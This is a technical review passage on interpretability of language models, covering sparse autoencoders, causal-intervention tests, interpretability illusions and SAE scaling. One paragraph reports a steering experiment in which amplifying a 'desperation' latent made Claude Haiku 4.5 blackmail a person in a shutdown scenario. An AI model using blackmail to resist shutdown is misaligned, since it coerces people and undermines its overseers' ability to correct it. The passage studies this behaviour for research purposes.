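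*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods in two tracks. The circuit track tests methods for finding important connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. It measures the faithfulness of circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, so that a method isn't judged on one arbitrary size. One score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The other is the area between that curve and 1, so it also penalises circuits that outperform the model. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 0.5 across half of the size range and 1.5 across the other half, the first score would be 1, which looks perfect, but the second would be 0.5, where 0 is ideal.

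Gradient estimates did best overall. On the indirect-object task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the version from the sparse-feature-circuits study had a distance of 0.01 from the ideal curve, compared with 0.49 for exact patching, which patches each connection separately, and 0.72 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did worse because it is slow, so they ran it on too few examples, and because the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many together.

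The other track tests features, starting from a variable that the model might compute, such as the carry in addition. The carry is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47. Researchers use a method to pick the features that might represent the carry, then copy those features' values from the second sum into the first. If they do represent the carry, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy described in the previous section, which is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer.

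The supervised method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns directions that make these swaps work. For the unsupervised methods, a trained mask selects the best units from a fixed set, which may be neurons (again, coordinates of the activation), principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) or SAE latents. The simplest baseline swaps the whole activation. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

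| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, questions about colours | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Position of the right option, same questions | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Answer letter, school science questions | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
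| Position of the right option, same questions | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

The SAE latents scored below the neurons in every row. For the position of the correct option, even swapping the whole activation scored higher than swapping latents, comparing each method at its best layer. This is a poor result for SAEs because the neurons here are single coordinates of the residual stream, which superposition gives us the least reason to trust as units.

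However, the score measures only whether a swap works. The mask may select many coordinates, none of which has to mean anything by itself, so the result doesn't show that neurons are easier to understand. It does show that these SAEs did not isolate the variables better than the raw activations did. DAS did better than neurons in most cases, which suggests that useful directions exist but do not align with the coordinates. No method reliably found the carry, which the model may not compute.

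The benchmark remains open to new methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports two later entries in the features track, both extensions of DAS. On a task from RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about cities, these entries raised the average accuracy for a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%. Nobody entered a new SAE. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. This is less of a worry for SAEs because their training never involves the variable.

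### Two latents for "green"

Researchers usually describe a latent using the passages that activate it most and the tokens it directly promotes. In May 2026, Goel and colleagues showed that two latents can look alike on both measures but affect the model's output differently. When they asked a model for the colour of grass in one word, two latents from similar middle layers fired on the same token of the prompt. Both were most active in computer code about the colour green and promoted tokens related to green. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

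Their downstream connections explain the difference. The researchers ranked these connections by TWERA, which combines the weights between latents with how often they are active together. Latent A connects to latents that predict the digits of hex codes, which represent colours in web pages. Latent B connects to latents for naming colours in various languages, including one that promotes saying "green". This suggested that A should matter when the model is asked for a hex code. When Goel and colleagues asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

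They then collected ten groups of three to five lookalike latents. In each group, inhibiting only one of the latents changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely to be that one, with different information each time. The normalised rank of the right latent is

(rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

so 0 means first place, 1 means last, and guessing would average 0.5.

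| Information about each latent | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Passages that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Passages and the tokens it promotes directly | 0.446 |
| Passages and downstream latents | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the activating passages alone, the model did little better than guessing. Downstream connections helped more than directly promoted tokens, but even with all the information, the average result was slightly worse than second place out of four. The test used only ten groups, and because Goel and colleagues selected latents that look alike, it does not measure how often ordinary descriptions mislead.

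They applied the same approach to a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises this as a test and refuses to blackmail the person. Several latents seemed to concern desperation. Most connected to latents about discussing it, but one connected to latents about experiencing desperation and acting on it. Amplifying that latent made Haiku blackmail the person, while amplifying the others did not. This shows that amplifying the latent can cause the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the latent would be responsible if Haiku blackmailed someone without steering. Goel and colleagues describe all of this work as preliminary.

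### Why activations are a poor guide to effects

A latent can predict a model's output without affecting it. Natural text shows how the output varies with a latent, but not what would happen if the latent alone changed. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a simple example in which two coordinates of the activation are always equal and the output depends only on the second. The first coordinate then predicts the output perfectly, but steering it alone has no effect. More text of the same kind wouldn't reveal this, because the two coordinates would still be equal. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an intervention moves the activation in a direction that the observed activations do not cover, no score based on those observations can determine even the sign of the intervention's effect.

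One study compared two ways of predicting a latent's effect on the output of GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. One fits a straight line between the latent's strength at the last token and the model's output, and the other uses the gradient. In one example, Gemma-2-9B was given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent ranked first by FDFI, a recent statistical measure of feature importance, barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, so that latent had been suppressing the correct answer.

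Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91–97% of cases, and the straight-line fit in only 17–35%. The fit scored below chance partly because it uses only the last token, where many of the latents never fire, and Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no effect as wrong. Still, gradients were also better at identifying which latents to intervene on, though they are reliable only for moderate changes. When the researchers steered at five times a latent's highest observed activation, the result usually differed from the prediction by more than half of the predicted effect.

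### Reading effects from the weights

A description based on a latent's activations covers what its encoder vector responds to, but not what its decoder vector writes. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, interpret both vectors directly from the weights. They compare the encoder vector with the token embeddings, as Dunefsky and colleagues did for the surname latent in GPT-2. To find which tokens the latent promotes, they take the dot products of the decoder vector with the output weights. For example, one latent in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice".

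Liu and Deng called a latent "semantic" if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and in embedding, and its scores are concentrated on few tokens. On the output side, which concerns the tokens a latent promotes, about a quarter of the latents in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B qualified. In Llama-3.1-8B, the output-side share rose from almost zero in the early layers to over 50% in the last. The share on the input side, which concerns the tokens that activate a latent, started high and fell to almost nothing after the first third of the model. Descriptions of what activates a Llama latent may therefore be most informative in early layers, and descriptions of what it promotes may be most informative in late layers. Gemma uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them at the output, and its two sides show a similar pattern. The exact shares depend on Liu and Deng's thresholds, but the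 pattern across layers was fairly stable.

They then ablated 100 semantic latents per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on the prompt that activated it most, and measured the change in the logit of the latent's top token. In 88–100% of comparisons, this change was larger than the change from ablating a non-semantic latent of similar strength at the same position. The median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for the semantic latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison latents. This is good evidence that the decoder's weights predict which tokens a latent promotes, at least where it is most active. It doesn't test the input side, because ablation removes only the latent's output.

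Latents that promote no coherent group of tokens may still matter. Some influence what later attention heads attend to, as the "refuse and redirect" latent did in the harm-pressure study, and Liu and Deng also compute each decoder vector's effect on the queries and keys of the next layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes that a latent can make a coherent contribution without always pushing the logits in one direction. A latent's encoder and decoder can also fail to match. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of toy models, points out that a decoder vector may point exactly along a real feature even though the encoder never activates the latent when that feature is present.

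Larger surveys suggest that a latent's typical effect is much smaller than its effect on its best prompt. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied latents tied to a single word and averaged each latent's effect over all the positions where it was active. In 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE, ablating these latents lowered the logit of their word significantly more than ablating comparison latents did. But only 13% of the latents for ordinary nouns changed the logit by more than 0.1 in either direction, compared with 58% of those for numbers. An effect can therefore be statistically significant in most layers even when most individual latents make little difference.

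The results also varied between collections of SAEs. After ablating a latent, Cho and colleagues checked whether its word kept roughly its previous rank in a readout from the same layer. It did for 96–98% of the Llama Scope latents but only 62–71% of the Gemma Scope latents on Gemma 2. The high Llama Scope rate suggests that other latents supplied the same information. Cho and colleagues suspect that differences in SAE training explain the gap, but they tested Llama Scope only on Llama-based models and Gemma Scope only on Gemma, so the models themselves could also be responsible. However, on the same two Gemma models, latents for the same words had stronger effects in BatchTopK SAEs than in Gemma Scope, so a causal result for a latent in one SAE may not hold for its counterpart in another.

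## Can an explanation pass a causal test and still be wrong?

A successful intervention does not always support the explanation behind it. Replacing Texas with California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku produced "Sacramento", which seemed good evidence that the model works out the state as a separate step. But an intervention like this may work through a route that the model does not normally use, or other explanations may pass the same test. If the method is flexible enough, an explanation may even pass on a network that cannot do the task.

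### Patching along a misleading direction

If features are directions, it makes sense to patch a single direction instead of a whole activation. Let a_A and a_B be the activations on prompts A and B, and let v be a direction of length 1. Patching from A into B along v gives

a_B + (v · a_A − v · a_B) v

The result has A's value along v and is otherwise the same as a_B. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can change the model's answer even when the model does not use v to produce it. Two dimensions are enough:

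- The first coordinate is causally disconnected. It differs between the prompts, but nothing later in the model reads it.
- The second coordinate is dormant. It could change the answer, but it has the same value on both prompts.

Let a_A be (1, 0), a_B be (−1, 0) and v be (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two axes. The values along v are 0.71 and −0.71, so the patch adds about (1, 1) to a_B, giving (0, 1). The second coordinate now has a value that neither prompt produces, and the answer changes. Patching either coordinate alone, or the whole activation, would have no effect, because the model ignores the first coordinate and the second is the same on both prompts. The patch along v changes the answer only because v combines the two coordinates, so a difference in the disconnected one changes the dormant one.

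Inside an MLP block, an explanation can easily pass a causal test and still be wrong. The block has more neurons than outputs, so its second matrix maps many directions in the neurons' activations to zero, and prompts may well differ along some of these directions. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for the order of the two names in GPT-2 small's indirect-object task. They found a direction that seemed to represent this order, but it was in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the known circuit. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further checks, so they do not reject DAS altogether.

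They connect the illusion to fact editing, in which researchers make a small change to a weight matrix so that the model, for example, places the Eiffel Tower in a different city. Such an edit can work by activating a dormant direction, which would explain an earlier finding that edits succeed even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, object to calling these cases illusions in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). Makelov and colleagues had tested for an illusion by removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output of the next weights, then patching along the remainder. They counted the direction as illusory if most of the effect disappeared.

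The reply applies this test to a tiny network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the third unit carries the signal. Part of that unit's direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output, and removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). If x is 1, patching the third unit from a run where x is 5 raises the output from 1 to 5. Patching along the remainder raises it only to 1.8, a fifth of the effect, so the test would reject a good direction.

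However, this result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code rescales it to length 1 and expect this to make the problem worse, but in this network rescaling gives the full output of 5. The example therefore does not show that the test, as Makelov and colleagues ran it, rejects good directions. The general point is sounder, since activations also vary in ways that later weights ignore, and even a faithful direction will usually include some of that variation.

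The reply's criticism of the experiments is stronger. The direction in the MLP layer produced the predicted answer on only about 4% of swaps, compared with 70% for one in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had relied mainly on how far the logit difference fell. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name has the rest, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. In the experiments on factual recall, they trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so it only had to produce the other answer. Requiring a high success rate on new examples would probably have ruled out these cases, although the two-dimensional construction remains valid.

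### Many explanations for one small network

An intervention that works through the model's normal route may still fit several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to enumerate the candidates. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this, for example, by combining "at least one" with "both", or by combining "the first without the second" with "the second without the first".

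They searched in two ways:

- **Starting from circuits.** They ran every possible circuit on its own, with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that fit the activations of each circuit's neurons. There were 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.
- **Starting from algorithms.** There are 56 ways to build XOR from AND, OR and NOT within the depth they allowed. They tested two of these and looked for neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps. Both algorithms fit, with 159 different alignments that had perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

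Some of these explanations describe the same algorithm in different neurons, but most are incompatible with one another. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning? (2026)* also notes that agreement under interventions does not settle where a network represents a variable. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out either.

The problem got worse as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

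It is uncertain how much of this applies to language models. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Language models perform many tasks at once, so they may also have fewer explanations. But they also contain redundant routes, such as the backup heads in GPT-2, and these are one source of competing circuits.

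### Maps that fit any algorithm

The alignments in the XOR network assigned each variable to particular neurons. To find variables spread over many neurons, researchers transform the activation with an invertible map, swap some coordinates of the result, and transform it back. DAS uses a rotation as the map, but the definition of causal abstraction, the formal account of such tests, allows more complex maps.

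Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any restriction on the map, every algorithm that solves a task fits every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
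- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The activation at each layer therefore identifies the input, and a complicated enough map can use it to look up the value each of the algorithm's variables should have. After a swap, the map can convert the result into an activation that produces the required answer. In effect, the map carries out the algorithm, regardless of how the network works. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting. The theorem does not guarantee that training can find such a map.

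They therefore tried to train such maps, using small invertible neural networks. In randomly initialised Pythia models, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on the indirect-object task, for an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. These models could not do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can. They also got over 80% with a small untrained network on a task comparing two pairs of objects, which has only two possible answers. But for one algorithm, which copies the first object before answering, accuracy stayed around 50%. They attribute this to maps that were not powerful enough.

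Researchers usually respond by restricting the maps, most simply to rotations or other linear functions. When Sutter and colleagues followed a Pythia model with 410 million parameters through training, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout, even before training. This favours the linear maps, although Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the preference formally. The restriction assumes that the model represents the variables linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, though there are examples in small networks. That makes linear maps a reasonable default, but researchers who use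 only linear tools are unlikely to find a non-linear representation if one exists.

Testing on new data is another safeguard. When the training and test sentences shared no names, the non-linear map did badly on the test sentences. It had evidently learned something about particular names rather than a general representation of their order.

### Linear maps can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that linear maps can also let a wrong explanation pass a causal test. The paper used a rotation followed by a linear transformation of only two coordinates, which is slightly more flexible than DAS. This map could control the carry in two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B, a variable that no method in the MIB benchmark had reliably found.

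They then looked at how the model's answers varied over the plane formed by the two coordinates. One direction separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and a perpendicular direction raises or lowers the answer by ten. The map had combined these two directions, just as the patch along (0.71, 0.71) combines the disconnected and dormant coordinates. Removing the plane reduced the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so addition hardly depends on it, although self-repair may hide some of the damage. They could also use the carry information to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which is inconsistent with the plane representing a carry.

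They also invented a rule of grammar in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. There is no reason to expect Pythia-1B to follow this rule, but they trained a map that let them control whether the model assigned a higher probability to "is" or "are" by swapping the gender of the subject.

For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on the real rule, in which the verb agrees with the subject's number. This time each prompt already lay in the part of the plane that produces its own answer, so the direction that separated the prompts could also change the verb. Plotting the plane is therefore a useful check on a successful swap.

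This version of the argument avoids much of the dispute about directions that later weights ignore, because the model may use both directions, but for different things. The mistake is to treat them as one feature. Unrelated directions are hard to define exactly, and the study offers only sufficient conditions. Gender and verb number are a clear case, while the carry needed the extra evidence from ablation.

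### Explanations as statistical estimates

Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time reported brain regions that predicted social emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability research is open to the same kind of error, and that researchers should treat explanations as statistical estimates. They would first specify which questions an explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure error. The quantity to minimise is then

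L(e) = average over questions of D(true answer, answer predicted by explanation e)

where D measures the error. If several explanations share the lowest value, researchers should report all of them.

For example, suppose a model copies its input, 0 or 1, into two components A and B and outputs A OR B. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all predict the model's output correctly for every input. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. Interventions can rule both out. If the input is 0 but we force A to be 1, the model outputs 1, whereas the circuit {B} predicts 0. Forcing B to be 1 rules out {A} in the same way, which leaves only {A, B}. Testing more interventions can therefore reduce the number of explanations, but in a large model nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish them.

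An explanation should also do better on the real model than the same method does on a model without the mechanism. For a circuit, such a null test could work as follows:

1. Run a circuit search on the trained model, with a fixed limit on size, and measure how closely the circuit reproduces the model's outputs.
2. Make B copies of the model with random weights. Run the same search on each copy and score the circuit it finds against that copy's own outputs.
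3. Calculate p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 copies matches the original score, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If two match it, p is 3/21, or about 0.14, and the circuit could easily be a product of the search. Randomising only one block of the model tests a narrower claim about what that block contributes. None of these comparisons can show that a circuit is unique, since several circuits in the same trained model could pass.

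Méloux and colleagues tried the test on probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. In BERT, an older language model, probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer. But at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model, presumably because much of the information is already in the words and survives random processing. However, probes for the latitude and longitude of places did clearly better in the final layers of Pythia-160M than in copies with random transformer blocks, so training had added something.

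### When a non-unique explanation is good enough

On a pragmatic view, an explanation doesn't have to be unique, and it is good enough if it predicts what the model will do or lets people control it. In their study of XOR, Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. They also point out that Wu and colleagues defended DAS partly on these grounds.

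This is reasonable as long as researchers use the explanation only for the kinds of prediction they have tested. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, and the difference appears only near a magnet. Similarly, someone who thinks that the A OR B model uses only A will predict its output correctly for every input. But if they remove A to stop an unwanted behaviour, B will still produce it.

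## How much of a large model's activity does a sparse autoencoder capture?

An explanation based on an SAE's latents leaves out whatever the SAE does not reconstruct. In the small model Pythia-70M, the unreconstructed part was 1–15% of the variance. Large models represent many more concepts, and even dictionaries with millions of latents have usually left a larger share unexplained.

### From single layers to whole model families

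In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues showed in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that SAEs could find interpretable latents in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, even in images, although the SAE was trained only on text. All three dictionaries used fewer than 300 latents per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance. The share of dead latents, meaning those that never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, was 2% in the smallest dictionary and 65% in the largest, which therefore had only about 12 million working latents.

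A month later, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) described a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4, trained on activations for 40 billion tokens from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. Only 7% of the latents were dead, partly because the researchers initialized the encoder as a copy of the decoder and partly because they added a training term that uses dead latents to reconstruct what the others miss.

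Each of these dictionaries covers a single layer of a single model, but open suites of SAEs now cover every layer of whole families of smaller models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released SAEs and transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, and *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, May 2026) released SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models.

| | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, from 1.7 to 35 billion parameters |
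| Where the SAEs read | Attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream | Residual stream |
| Latents per SAE | 16,000 or 256,000 at every layer, and up to 1 million at four layers | 32,000 to 128,000 |
| Active latents per token | About 10 to 150 | 50 or 100 |

Building such suites takes a lot of storage and compute. Google DeepMind's announcement of *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over 1 trillion parameters across the trained dictionaries, many times the size of the models they describe. The training section of *Qwen-Scope* gives neither how much compute was used nor any reconstruction scores.

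### Explained variance and L0

Explained variance compares the SAE with a trivial rival that always returns the average activation:

variance unexplained = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 10 from h̄, and the SAE's average squared error is 2, it leaves 20% of the variance unexplained and explains 80%.

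Some papers divide by the average of ‖h‖² instead. If h̄ has a squared length of 90, that average is 100, and the same SAE has an error of 2%. We therefore can't compare error scores from two papers without checking what each divides by.

The error also means little without the L0, because rebuilding an activation becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions. Even a low error with a low L0 does not guarantee a useful dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible activation. It would rebuild each activation perfectly with one active latent, but we would learn nothing from it about the model's structure.

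Explained variance also counts every direction equally, whether or not the model uses it. Researchers therefore replace the original activation with the reconstruction and measure how much the language model's predictions worsen. McDougall and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream consistently worsened predictions more than those on MLP or attention outputs, although the share of unexplained variance was similar. This makes sense because the residual stream carries everything that earlier layers have written, while an MLP block's output is only one addition to it.

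### Why 98% of the loss recovered can be a poor result

A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5%, and a loss of 2.2 to 11.1%. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2.0 and inserting the SAE raises it to 2.2. To put this rise on a scale, many papers compare it with the damage from setting the whole activation to zero. If zeroing gives a loss of 12, then

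loss recovered = (12 − 2.2) / (12 − 2.0) = 0.98

or 98%. The score flatters the SAE because the comparison is so easy to beat. Guessing evenly among 100,000 tokens would give a loss of 11.5, so the zeroed model is worse than one that has learned nothing. An SAE that raised the loss to 3.0 would still recover 90%.

Gao and colleagues prefer to ask how much training compute a model would need to reach the same loss. This requires a curve that relates loss to compute for similar models. For illustration, let the curve be

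loss = 1.5 + 0.5 × C^(−0.15)

where C is training compute as a share of what the original model used. At C = 1 the loss is 2.0. For a loss of 2.2, C^(−0.15) has to be 1.4, which gives C ≈ 0.11. On this scale, the SAE that recovered 98% of the loss has turned the model into the equivalent of one trained with about a tenth of the compute. The conversion is sensitive to the curve, since an exponent of 0.10 instead of 0.15 would give about 3%.

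The real figures for GPT-4 are similar to the invented ones. Inserting the 16-million-latent dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zeroing, but the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. This comparison equates only average loss. It doesn't mean that the dictionary contains a tenth of GPT-4's features, or that GPT-4 with the SAE inserted behaves like a particular smaller model. But late in training, large increases in compute lower the loss only slightly, so a small rise in loss may represent a lot of what the model has learned.

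### Inserting SAEs at several layers

The GPT-4 test replaced the activation at only one layer. Studying a circuit of latents requires dictionaries at several layers, and without error terms their reconstruction errors may accumulate. If five SAEs each raised the loss by 0.2 and the increases added up, the loss would be 3.0. Loss recovered would still be 90%, but the compute equivalent on the curve above would fall to 0.07%.

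The rises may not simply add up. If two SAEs miss the same information, the second does little further harm. But a later SAE may also do worse because its input is already distorted. Errors grew from layer to layer in Anthropic's replacement model, which matched the original's most likely token on half of the test passages. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) warn that replacing several layers at once can produce interactions that the single-layer results don't predict. They also note that separate dictionaries may each use latents on information that the residual stream carries forward from earlier layers. To avoid this, their SAEs for later layers learn only the part of the activation that a linear map from an earlier layer fails to predict.

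### How the error falls as dictionaries grow

Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better. Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both found that an SAE's training loss falls roughly as a power of the compute used to train it. These relationships, called scaling laws, let researchers choose settings for a large dictionary from experiments on small ones.

For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the unexplained variance L with n latents, of which k are active on each token:

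L = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The left-hand term shrinks as n grows. The right-hand term does not contain n at all, so it is a floor that no number of latents can get below. Putting numbers into the formula gives roughly these shares of unexplained variance:

| Active latents per token | 1 million latents | 16 million latents | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
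| 32 | 36% | 30% | 20% |
| 128 | 28% | 23% | 18% |

The improvement from left to right takes much more compute. The number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, so 16 times as many latents need about six times as many tokens. Compute depends on the product of the two, so the larger dictionary takes almost a hundred times as much compute to train as the smaller one, for a reduction of five or six percentage points.

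Gao and colleagues hadn't expected a floor, but including one made the formula fit substantially better. They suggest that activations may contain other structure, or noise, that a sparse dictionary can't capture efficiently. The floor is still an extrapolation, and the formula holds only when few latents are active. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that error falls more slowly with dictionary size in larger models.

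### Rare concepts

Some of the concepts a sparse autoencoder misses are rare in the training text. Claude 3 Sonnet can name all the London boroughs, and tens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. They also checked 100–200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training text.

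The relationship was regular enough to be useful. A dictionary became more likely than not to include a concept at a frequency slightly below one over the number of its working latents. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion working latents, some 80 times as many as the largest one for Sonnet had. If an SAE must also see each concept a fixed number of times to learn it, the training data has to grow in the same proportion, and the compute would rise by a factor of several thousand. (The gentler growth in training tokens that Gao and colleagues measured can't continue forever, as they acknowledge, because each latent would eventually get almost no data.)

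A dictionary can represent a concept without having a single latent for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A larger dictionary can split an existing latent into several or add latents for new concepts. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, while a group of earthquake latents in the two larger dictionaries had no counterpart in the smallest.

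### Error that more latents do not remove

If rare concepts were the whole problem, the error should consist of features that the dictionary has not learned yet. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a matrix B that predicts the error from the activation:

h − ĥ ≈ B h

If the activation is (3, 2) and the dictionary has a latent for the first coordinate but none for the second, the error is (0, 2). A matrix that keeps only the activation's second coordinate predicts this error exactly. Unlearned features therefore tend to leave linear error. If the dictionary also has a latent for the second coordinate, but that latent fires only when the coordinate is above 1, the error equals the coordinate below 1 and is zero above it. No matrix can predict this error from the activation,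 so it is nonlinear.

The matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. Wider dictionaries had less linear error, as expected if they learn more features. But in the middle layers, at a fixed L0, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew more than tenfold. In other layers it shrank somewhat. The tokens that larger dictionaries reconstructed poorly were also mostly the same as for smaller ones, so a small SAE's errors can be used to predict where a large one will have high error.

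Nonlinear error affects the model too. When Engels and colleagues added either kind of error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of the error they added. To test whether a better encoder would fix mistakes like the threshold in the example, they replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of latents. The search reduced the unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error.

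They infer that nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features than linear error, and that larger dictionaries alone may never remove it. The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. The finding that nonlinear error persists as dictionaries grow is better supported, because it is consistent with the floor that Gao and colleagues found in a different model with a different method.

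### Can curved features absorb all the latents?

A larger dictionary may also spend its new latents on features it already has. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of allocation. Feature i is present on a share p_i of tokens, and the SAE gives it n_i latents. The quantity to minimise is

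p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

where L_i(n_i) is the loss that remains on feature i when it is present. For a feature with a single direction, one latent removes most of the loss and further latents are useless. An SAE would then learn features in order of frequency, much as Templeton and colleagues observed. For a feature that forms a curve or surface, such as the ring of weekdays, each additional latent can cover a smaller stretch more sparsely, so the loss may keep falling slowly.

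Suppose a curved feature is present on 10% of tokens, and its loss on those tokens is n^(−0.05) when n latents represent it. One more latent then reduces the total loss by about 0.1 × 0.05 × n^(−1.05). A latent for a simple feature found on one token in a million reduces it by up to 0.000001. The curved feature will therefore get about 3,300 latents before that rare feature gets one, and about 2.4 million before a feature found on one token in a billion gets one.

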